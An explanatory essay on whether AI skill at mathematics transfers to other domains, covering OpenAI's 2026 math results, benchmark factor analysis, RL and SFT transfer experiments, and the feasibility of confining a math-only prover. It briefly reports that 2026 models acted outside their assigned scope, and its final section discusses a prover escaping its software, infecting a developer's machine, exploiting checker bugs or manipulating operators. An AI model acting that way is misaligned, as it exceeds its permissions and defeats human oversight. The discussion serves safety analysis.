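The most famous of OpenAI's results that autumn concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. They took about 88 hours, and Astra spent another 17 hours translating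 the proof into Lean and checking it. OpenAI attempted several famous problems at once, and Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimated that all the text the agents produced would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

It is hard to tell how much the agents benefited from other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge for almost a year, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour of their progress. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work and that the proofs differ significantly, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If the data did help, the result would be weaker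 evidence of what a general model can discover by itself.

Some of these successes needed neither an unreleased model nor a large budget. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians used its ordinary chat window, where anyone can also ask about chemistry or computer security.

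### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one problem could lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI may have left out minor results.

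The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the usual procedure, one on a special case of the Hodge Conjecture and the other on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann Hypothesis.

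The second of these manuscripts claims that the function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the full hypothesis implies this, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI's argument is sound. Many of the other manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that those without them could contain errors. As Xena's count showed, even a paper with Lean code may lack a formal statement of its main theorem.

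It is not known whether the model is general or specialised. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" and links it to the Navier–Stokes result. Companies usually call a model "frontier" when it is among the most capable overall, but the word doesn't exclude heavy extra training on mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI had credited an internal model with resolving more than 100 open problems after less than a month of training. OpenAI is unlikely to have built a specialised mathematics model from scratch in that time, but the model could be either a general one or an existing one trained further on proofs.

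The new model seems more likely to be general. OpenAI described the unit-distance model as general-purpose, the August results came from a version of its main product, and the company is working towards releasing the new model. But until OpenAI describes the training or outsiders test the model on other subjects, the manuscripts are poor evidence about whether exceptional skill in mathematics comes with exceptional skill elsewhere.

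### The same models outside mathematics

OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model allows a more direct comparison, because the company also used it for programming. In August 2025 OpenAI entered a system in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where its score would have placed it sixth among 330 human contestants. Brown said that the system included the mathematical Olympiad model, unchanged, and that this model had been OpenAI's best at competitive programming in tests. A month later, OpenAI's general models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest. Gemini solved ten, and the best human team eleven.

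Contest programming is close to mathematics, and a program can check the answers in both, but the newer models are also capable in fields less like mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the same month that OpenAI named it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its safety rules. Astra also did the Navier–Stokes formalisation, which is programming as well as mathematics.

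Anthropic's Claude models have a similar range. Besides the Riemann proof, Anthropic used one to find weaknesses in cryptography, which Willison says cost $100,000. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, so the credit for the biology is less clear than for the proof. General models tested in 2026 also sometimes acted outside the scope their testers had assigned.

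### What a common factor can explain

Models that score high on one benchmark (a standard set of questions) tend to score high on others. Factor analysis is a method for testing whether a single hidden quantity could account for this pattern.

Suppose that we test a large number of models on mathematics, coding and chemistry. We then calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if the scores rise in perfect step and 0 if they have no such relationship:

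| | Coding | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | | 0.56 |

Suppose each score depends on one common factor, plus influences that affect only that benchmark. Let m, c and h be the correlations of mathematics, coding and chemistry with the factor. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their correlations with the factor, so mc = 0.72, mh = 0.63 and ch = 0.56. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives m² = 0.81, so m = 0.9, and therefore c = 0.8 and h = 0.7.

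Squaring each number gives the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for: 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 49% for chemistry, or about 65% on average. With only three benchmarks, a single factor can often match the correlations exactly, so the fit means little. With twelve benchmarks, twelve numbers have to reproduce 66 correlations, one for each pair, which is a much harder test.

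David Ilić applied the method to language models in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). He used the results of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In a 2024 study of 591 models and 12 tests, Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few models, so these samples contain far fewer independent cases than their size suggests. The models in both studies also predate the current reasoning models.

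The common factor is real in the sense that a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score fairly well. But this correlation doesn't show that learning mathematics improved the models' coding, because developers trained them on all the fields at once.

Benchmark scores in different subjects can be perfectly correlated even if practice in one subject does nothing for the others. For example, three companies might train models on mathematics, coding and chemistry. The first gives each subject one unit of training, the second gives each two, and the third gives each three. If each unit adds 20 points, the first model scores 20 on every benchmark, the second 40 and the third 60. The correlations are all exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for 100% of the variation. Yet if the third company dropped mathematics altogether, its model would still score 60 in coding.

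Real companies differ in much the same way. A richer company can afford a larger network, more data and more practice in every subject, and a newer model usually has more of all three. The common factor may largely measure how much each model's developer invested. It could also reflect transfer from mathematics, transfer from coding to mathematics, or general reasoning learned from ordinary text. The Olympiad model's success at programming is similarly hard to interpret, because OpenAI had not kept code out of the model's training.

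Sutherland told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, that he thinks some AI companies focus on mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence. Mathematical ability can be a good proxy because it rises with general ability, even if training on mathematics does little to improve general ability. In that case, a developer who wanted an AI only for mathematics could leave other subjects out of its training and get a much narrower system. If training on mathematics does improve other abilities, leaving those subjects out would narrow the system less.

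### Uneven skill

General models are much better at some tasks than others. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed benchmark scores and found a second pattern besides general capability. Claude models of that time were unusually good at tasks that required tools and many steps, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. So skill at mathematics can partly separate from other skills even when the same training covers all of them. Claude's later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows that such a gap need not last.

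Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes much of the unevenness to differences in how easily tasks can be verified. According to The Decoder, he argues that RL works well where there is a right answer or another clear signal of success, as in mathematics, coding and games. For other tasks, developers depend on weaker methods such as imitation, or on the hope that the model's skills will generalise. The Decoder reported that progress in creative work and strategy had stalled. If practice at proof transferred fully to these tasks, a model that became excellent at proof should have improved at them too.

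The unevenness extends into mathematics. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard who helped write a human version of the unit-distance proof, told The Washington Post in August 2026 that the top models explain their work badly. They spend too long on the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones, and she thinks they can't quite tell which parts are hard. Karpathy's explanation fits this case well, because the correctness of a proof is much easier to score automatically than a reader's confusion.

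One of OpenAI's August results built on earlier work by Andreas Thom. Thom called the AI's problem-solving very clever, but said that the new concepts emerged only when people engaged with the proof. He and a colleague quickly published a simpler version of the argument that went further. Thom's remark about concepts resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between finding proofs and understanding mathematics, though Thom was talking about a general model.

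A model's other skills can lag behind its mathematics and still be strong by human standards. If a model is better than any mathematician at proof and as good as an experienced professional at breaking into computers, its skills are very uneven, but it isn't confined to mathematics in the sense that matters for security.

### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after the 2025 Olympiad. He argued in detail that, for several years around 2030, AI could plausibly be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that an AI could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem that a mathematician could solve in about ten years.

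Hilton's main reason was that a computer can check mathematics easily. Researchers have usually needed only a modest effort to produce superhuman AI in fields with that advantage, such as board games. He thought developers needed two more things to go beyond human mathematicians. The first was an automatic supply of varied problems at every level of difficulty, since people can't write enough exercises for a system that is better than they are. The second was reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one, so that the system could not earn rewards by fooling a lenient grader. He considered both within reach.

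Most jobs lack such an easy check. An AI learning to run a small business might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and developers would have to build ways to collect that feedback on a large scale. Hilton thought this could put other work two to five years or more behind mathematics. He also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was then around 0.01% of the world economy. If it grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach about 1% by 2033. The industry's revenue has since grown faster than that, so this part of his argument is now weaker.

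One reader of Hilton's post doubted that formal translation was the most likely route. They guessed that OpenAI and Google had reached Olympiad gold by making models better at checking informal proofs, and argued that if such checking also worked for software, models would improve at software along with mathematics. Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven those results, but he thought the companies still relied on problems with known answers, which run out once the system surpasses people. He expected AI's skill at easily checked software tasks to stay close to its skill at mathematics, and its skill at most other work in the economy to lag.

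Another reply went further and argued that, because proofs correspond to programs, a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. But much of a programmer's work is finding out what a customer wants, and that can't be learned from a theorem.

Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. This matters a lot to his conclusion, because a model that is superhuman at everything easy to check could take over much of the programming in an AI laboratory. The reader who had questioned formal translation thought that fully automating this engineering could make AI progress about three times as fast. That could shorten the gap Hilton expected between mathematics and other work.

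Hilton saw a significant possibility that mathematical reasoning helps with other abilities, and thought this might already be happening in reasoning models. But he expected the effect to matter less as systems became superhuman, because further progress would depend more on intuitions specific to each branch of mathematics. He noted that specialised mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people, and that transfer is generally worse in machine learning.

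AI has since improved at mathematics quickly enough to make the first half of Hilton's forecast look cautious, though nobody has shown that a model meets his demanding definition. The second half could be true of a general model as well as a narrow one. A general model could be vastly better at proof than at running a business and still be good enough at persuasion or programming to cause harm. So even if Hilton is right about the order in which AI masters different kinds of work, a superhuman theorem prover might not be confined to mathematics.

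## Experiments that train on mathematics and test elsewhere

An experiment can show whether practice at mathematics improves a model's other skills, which benchmark scores that rise together can't. A researcher trains a copy of a model only on mathematics, then gives the original and the copy the same tests in other subjects. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the training caused the difference. But training can change scores without changing the model's skill, for example by teaching it to write answers in a form that the marking program recognises.

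### The same problems, two kinds of training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 models trained to reason with the models they started from. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (such as science and programming) and what they call non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions). Of the 15 models they list, 14 improved at other reasoning. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) got worse, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning (RL) improved.

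This comparison is biased in favor of RL. All six RL models started from base models, which have only been pretrained, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions. Almost any further training can make a base model better at answering questions, but if a model already answers them well, its performance can drop further.

Huan and colleagues then ran an experiment without this difference. They trained one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model wrote out its reasoning on each problem, and the base model learned to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer.

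For RL, the base model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked only the final answers, scoring each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the problem's average and lowered the probability of those below it. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Right attempts are then 0.75 above average and wrong ones 0.25 below, so training reinforces each right attempt more strongly than it penalizes each wrong one.

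These are the percentages that the model scored before and after:

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 (easier contest mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
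| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both methods nearly doubled the model's average score in mathematics. RL also raised its LiveCodeBench score by 11 points, although the training contained no programming exercises, and lowered none of its twelve test scores. SFT lowered the programming score by 8 points and also lowered all four non-reasoning scores.

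### The Transferability Index

To summarize results like these, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the score before training to get the relative gain, then average these gains within each group of tests. A group's index is its average gain divided by the average gain for mathematics, as a percentage. An index of 100 means the model improved as much in that group as in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse in that group.

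For RL and the four tests of other reasoning, in the order of the table, the calculation is:

```
Mathematics:      (328% + 309% + 45% + 21%) / 4  =  176%
Other reasoning:  (35% + 37% + 511% + 7%) / 4    =  148%
Index:            148 / 176                      =  84%
```

An index of 84 looks like nearly complete transfer, but it depends on one number. The model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench before training, so its rise to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of 511%, which swamps the other three tests. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15. The non-reasoning index depends on CoQA in the same way:

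| | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning | 84 | 86 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15 | −0.5 |
| Non-reasoning | 29 | −41 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 5 | −37 |

In place of 84 and 86, the 2025 preprint gives 79.6 and 68.6, which don't follow from its own scores. The SFT model's ACPBench score is also 68.6, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. The preprint also gives the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores average 51. None of these errors changes the direction of a result. But with the right figures, SFT is slightly ahead of RL on the index for other reasoning, because it did slightly better on ACPBench.

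The index also becomes unstable when a model has learned little mathematics. In a third version of the experiment, the base model imitated short solutions that the larger model had written without its usual long reasoning. Its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5.

Gains in percentage points are less sensitive to low starting scores. RL raised scores by an average of 26 points in mathematics, 10 on the three reasoning tests other than ACPBench, and 4 on the three non-reasoning tests other than CoQA. So depending on the measure, other reasoning improved somewhere between a seventh and a third as much as mathematics.

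### Better skill or better answers

A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer test questions. It may have learned the answer to a question and still be marked wrong because its output rambles or puts the answer where the grading program doesn't check.

On the planning test, ACPBench, the training probably taught all three models to give an answer that the program could mark, and most of the planning ability was probably there already. Huan and colleagues used ACPBench as a multiple-choice test, so random guessing would have beaten the base model's 10.7% unless each question had ten or more options. The version that imitated short solutions scored 69.3%, the highest of all, despite having learned hardly any mathematics.

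The losses may be misleading for the same reason. HaluEval asks a model to judge whether a text contains invented facts. A model that had forgotten everything could get about half of these questions right by guessing, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% more likely means that it wasn't answering in the expected form. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, it filled its reply with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which appear in the long solutions it had imitated.

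The programming result is harder to attribute to better formatting. The base model already solved 29.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so it could usually produce a program in a usable form, and a program that doesn't work fails its tests however neatly the model presents it. The science result is fairly good evidence too, because 42.6% is well above the 25% that guessing would give on a test with four options per question.

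*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), by Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia, supports the programming result. They applied RL on mathematics alone to two models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger one, and so had less to gain from a change of format. The training raised LiveCodeBench scores by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger. Programming is the skill outside mathematics with the best evidence of real improvement from mathematical training. This counts against confinement, because programming skill is also useful for breaking into computers.

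### Why RL does less damage

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had moved the model from its starting point. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens, and is zero when those probabilities are identical. On instructions such as the one about the email, the RL model's divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the model that had imitated short solutions. On mathematics, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

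RL probably changes the model less than SFT does because the model learns from its own attempts, which researchers call "on-policy" training. The model already tended to write such attempts, and training only makes them more or less likely. In SFT, the model has to adopt another writer's phrasing and habits, which can carry over into tasks where they don't help. The 2026 revision of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes from further experiments that on-policy training is what allows transfer, whether the signal comes from RL or from supervised learning.

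Other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) studied self-distillation, a form of on-policy training in which a model that has seen feedback on an attempt teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. After self-distillation on tasks that involve using software tools, a small Qwen model averaged 2.88% on science and mathematics, compared with 43.57% after ordinary RL on the same tasks. The damage was smaller when the teacher corrected only the part of an attempt after the first mistake.

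SFT may also look worse than it is because researchers stop it too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other subjects first falls during SFT on long solutions, then recovers and improves if training continues. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes through their data. A longer run, or one with smaller adjustments at each step, might have done less harm.

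For confining a prover built on a language model, the damage that training on mathematics does to its other abilities matters more than the small gains. If RL on proofs works like RL on ordinary mathematics, the model will keep nearly everything it knew about programming, chemistry and people. SFT looks more promising for narrowing a model, but if much of the loss is a change in how the model answers, the model still has the knowledge.

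### Training in six subjects

Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their experiment can't show whether training on mathematics works better or worse than training on other subjects. To compare subjects, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a collection of 92,000 exercises called Guru. A program or a small model can mark every exercise. The six domains are mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a short program will do without running it) and questions about tables of data.

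They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base with RL on 3,000 exercises from each domain, and another copy on all 18,000. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the base model. Each row is a domain the model trained on, and each column a domain it was tested on:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
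| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the model improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but improved much more at logic, simulation and tables when it had practised them directly. They suggest that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any kind of exercise can draw out that knowledge. They also suggest that the data contained fewer logic puzzles and tables, so the model had to learn those skills.

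The top row matters more for confining a prover. Training on any of the other domains improved mathematics, but training on mathematics improved the others rather little. For example, it improved science by only 5.2 points, whereas training on science improved mathematics by 16.5. Training on simulation improved each of code, science, logic and tables more than training on mathematics did.

Even these modest gains may be overstated. Cheng and colleagues tested each copy every ten steps and reported the version with the best average across all 13 tests, which favoured versions that did well outside their own domain. Each test had at most 200 questions, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

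*When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its score on MATH500 rose by about 20 points whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless it trained on those subjects. If practising puzzles can raise a mathematics score by about 20 points, much of the gain from training on mathematics may not come from learning mathematics either.

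Cheng and colleagues also compared ordinary mathematics exercises with harder ones. The harder set was better for mathematics, raising the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7. But the score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, was 73.1 after the harder exercises and 82.3 after the ordinary ones. Some scores outside mathematics collapsed during the harder training. On more difficult programming problems, the two versions scored about the same. A prover needs very hard exercises to surpass mathematicians, so its training may be the kind that transfers worst, though 200 training steps on one small model are weak evidence for that.

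Some published models trained mainly on mathematics do well on it but very poorly on some other tasks. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for a model of the same size trained on the whole Guru collection. On Zebra puzzles, which give clues such as "the dentist lives next to the red house" and ask who lives where, it scored 0.5% and the Guru model 45.2%. Even a grid filled in at random would earn partial credit, so Open-Reasoner-Zero was probably not producing a grid that the marking program could read. The Guru model, by contrast, had been trained on exactly these puzzles. The gap in scores therefore exaggerates the difference in the models' ability to reason about such problems.

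### The same training, opposite results

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, but the results depend on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3, an open model from Google, on identical mathematics data. RL improved both at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one model's score rose while the other's fell. So RL on mathematics can make a model worse at other subjects, although it did not in Huan and colleagues' own experiment. One of the six RL models they surveyed also got worse on the non-reasoning tests. SFT on mathematics lowered Gemma-3's scores in every other subject. It also lowered Qwen3's scores in many subjects, but raised them on tests of knowledge and planning. Adding programming exercises improved programming, but the gains did not extend to every other subject.

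Other studies of RL on mathematics fall between these extremes. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on programming and on a broad set of reasoning puzzles. Every RL method it tried kept the scores level or raised them slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that a model kept a more even set of skills after RL than after SFT, but that the absolute gains from RL outside mathematics were limited.

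If transfer came from a core that all reasoning shares, as Yudkowsky argued, the same mathematical training should help every model in roughly the same subjects. The contrast between Qwen3 and Gemma-3 counts against a simple version of that view. Yudkowsky could still be right, because he was talking about systems extremely good at proof, and these models are well below the level of the best teenage contestants. The contrast also means that a developer can't rely on tests of one model to predict what the same training will do to another.

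### Habits that may carry over

Where transfer does occur, one explanation is that the model learns habits of reasoning that are useful in many subjects. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied such habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using the number game Countdown. Suppose a player has to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The player tries 9 × 3 − 5, sees that the result is 22, and gives up on that approach. Since 24 − 9 = 15, the player then tries to make 15 from the other two numbers, and finds that 3 × 5 = 15. This attempt includes checking a result, backtracking, working backwards from the target and setting a subgoal.

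Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of similar size on this game with RL. Qwen, which already showed these habits, improved far more than Llama, which mostly lacked them. When Llama was first trained on some examples of the habits, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that reached wrong answers worked nearly as well as correct ones, so the model learned a way of working rather than facts about arithmetic.

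In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model by having it play a very simple form of poker against itself. They reported improvements of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. They attributed the improvements to habits such as breaking a problem down, considering cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probability.

But good habits are of limited use without knowledge of the subject. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as two abilities, producing a candidate answer and deciding whether to keep or revise it. In experiments on arithmetic, RL improved the second ability more than the first. On unfamiliar tasks, the model was limited mainly by the poor candidates it produced.

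An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model keeps every right answer, rejects four out of five wrong ones, and tries again after each rejection. It will end with a right answer 77% of the time in a subject where 40% of its candidates are right, but only 9% of the time in a subject where 2% are right. The same habit adds far more right answers in the subject where more of the model's candidates are right to begin with.

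The example favours the weaker subject, because it assumes that the model can detect mistakes there as well as in the stronger one. A prover that had learned to check every step of a proof might be unable to identify what to check in a letter meant to persuade a voter.

### What was there before

A more sceptical account is that RL teaches the model very little and mainly makes it use abilities it already had from pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this in 2025 using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right.

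Suppose that before RL, a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten test problems. After RL, it always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, RL has raised its score from 10% to 60%. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve all ten, while the trained one still solves six. In this example, RL makes the model more reliable on six problems but doesn't enable it to solve any new ones, and the model can no longer solve the other four.

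Yue and colleagues reported that RL does not improve pass@k when k is large. Cheng and colleagues found the same for their smaller Guru model on AIME problems, where the original model caught up at 64 attempts. But their 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its original however many attempts they allowed. On Zebra puzzles, both Guru models solved problems that their originals did not. The results also depended on how much randomness was allowed in the models' answers, so Cheng and colleagues treat pass@k as an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

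Cheng and colleagues describe some evidence for the sceptical account, from studies in which models improved at mathematics after RL with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or with a single exercise. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must have brought out something it could already do. Cheng and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who found that very long RL training produced strategies that the original model did not find even in a huge number of attempts, particularly on tasks where the original model was weak.

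The two accounts are compatible, because pretraining may supply the habits and RL may make the model use them more often. If so, a model that programs better after mathematical training could already have done so before it. Anyone assessing how dangerous a prover is should then look mainly at what it learned in pretraining, and test it with methods that bring out hidden skills.

### Formal proofs alone

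Nearly every model in these experiments was first pretrained on general text. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about provers like DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which started from a language model, but very little about a prover trained from scratch, because a network trained only on proofs has no knowledge of programming or people for RL to draw out.

The exercises were not formal proofs either. Most asked for a number or an expression, which the marking program compared with the right answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes closer to formal proof. It trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, with a separate checking program for each claim. For example, n = 40 is a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it gives 41 × 41. After RL, the model had improved in every branch of mathematics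 tested. In real analysis, which supplied only 6.7% of the training exercises, its score rose from 0.23 to 0.46. It also improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks, and this improvement came from RL, not from the imitation stage before it. But all of these tests were mathematical, so they show transfer only within mathematics.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model with RL on formal proofs alone and then tests it widely outside mathematics. Such an experiment would not be hard to run on a pretrained model. Researchers could train one copy on Lean proofs and another on a placebo, such as exercises that reward any answer in the right format. They could then briefly retrain both copies on ordinary questions, as a fair test of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would also require, and compare them outside mathematics.

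Researchers would learn more by repeating the tests as the prover improved than by making a single comparison at the end. If its advantage over the placebo kept growing as it solved harder theorems, that would support Yudkowsky's view that great skill at proof also produces the machinery for other tasks. If the advantage appeared early and then levelled off, the training had probably taught a few useful habits and brought out existing knowledge, and later progress was specific to mathematics. Hilton expected something like this when he argued that transfer would matter less as systems became superhuman. Researchers would need to run the comparison on several families of models, because Qwen3 and Gemma-3 responded very differently to the same data.

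A prover trained from scratch can't read a question about chemistry, so researchers would have to use the test proposed earlier for AlphaProof's network and measure how quickly it learns a new task. They could compare it with an untrained network of the same design and with one trained on something unrelated to proof, such as Go. They could do this now with a small network that proves simple theorems. But Yudkowsky's argument is about networks that are extremely good at proof, and nobody has yet trained one without starting from human text.

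## Attempts to give a model one skill and withhold others

Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to leave most of a language model's other skills in place, so a developer who wants a prover without those skills has to exclude them deliberately. The developer can keep unwanted subjects out of the training data, remove skills from a finished model, or try to make unwanted skills collect in one part of the network and then delete that part. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on small models and rarely with mathematics as the skill to keep.

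### Training on mathematics alone

In an online argument about AI safety, a participant called Logan said that an agent that only thinks about mathematical problems isn't going to take over the world. Logan added that the agent needn't even know the world exists, because it couldn't deduce this from first principles. Another participant agreed, and thought developers could keep the training data clean enough not to reveal the world's existence. Logan asked why the system needed any data at all, since DeepMind's MuZero had mastered board games without human examples, and whether anyone expected a system to derive the existence of the physical world from the Peano axioms.

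Logan is right that a system can't deduce from the theorems of arithmetic whether its universe contains people or computers, because the theorems would be the same either way. Someone objected that an agent whose only goal is to solve problems still needs computing power, which is why Bostrom's imagined agent took over the solar system. The reply was that developers will supply plenty of computing power anyway, but a better reply is that a system that has never encountered the idea of a computer can't plan to seize one.

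Logan's ally thought that an AI specializing in human biology might work out that it had operators and could manipulate them, but that pure mathematics contains too few clues for this. Training data that combined mathematics and programming would be harder to keep free of such clues. Developers would have to "dehumanize" the code by removing details, such as variable names, that hint at the outside world.

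Mathlib would need the same treatment. Its files open with a copyright notice with a year and the authors' names, and many of its definitions have explanations in English. A program could delete all of this and replace every remaining name with a number, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proofs.

A critic in the same argument doubted that developers would ever be so careful. Nobody knows how to secure a computer against people, the critic said, let alone against something superhuman that is running on it. The critic argued that even without unrelated skills such as snowboarding, the system could break out of its software and infect the machine of a developer who had logged in to debug it. Developers who had spent $10 million on training would also want to measure much more than its success at proofs. And people who wanted to understand the proofs, not just get yes-or-no answers, would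 have to communicate with the system a good deal.

The first step of the critic's story is plausible, because a prover can find a bug in its checker by trial and error. It is much less likely to infect a developer's machine that way, because doing so takes many correct steps in a row and training on proofs would reward none of them. Clean data therefore protects better against deliberate plans than against accidents, as long as nobody later gives the system other things to read.

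The critic also asked how a proof assistant could do anything that would save the world. The ally conceded the point and claimed only that developers could safely let a narrow assistant become better at mathematics than a general AI that knew about computers and people. In another discussion, a commenter who liked the idea of a mathematical specialist for safety research accepted that it couldn't stay safe at every level of ability. The commenter wanted it isolated, with people checking its results independently, and thought a company could take such precautions only if it was well ahead of its competitors.

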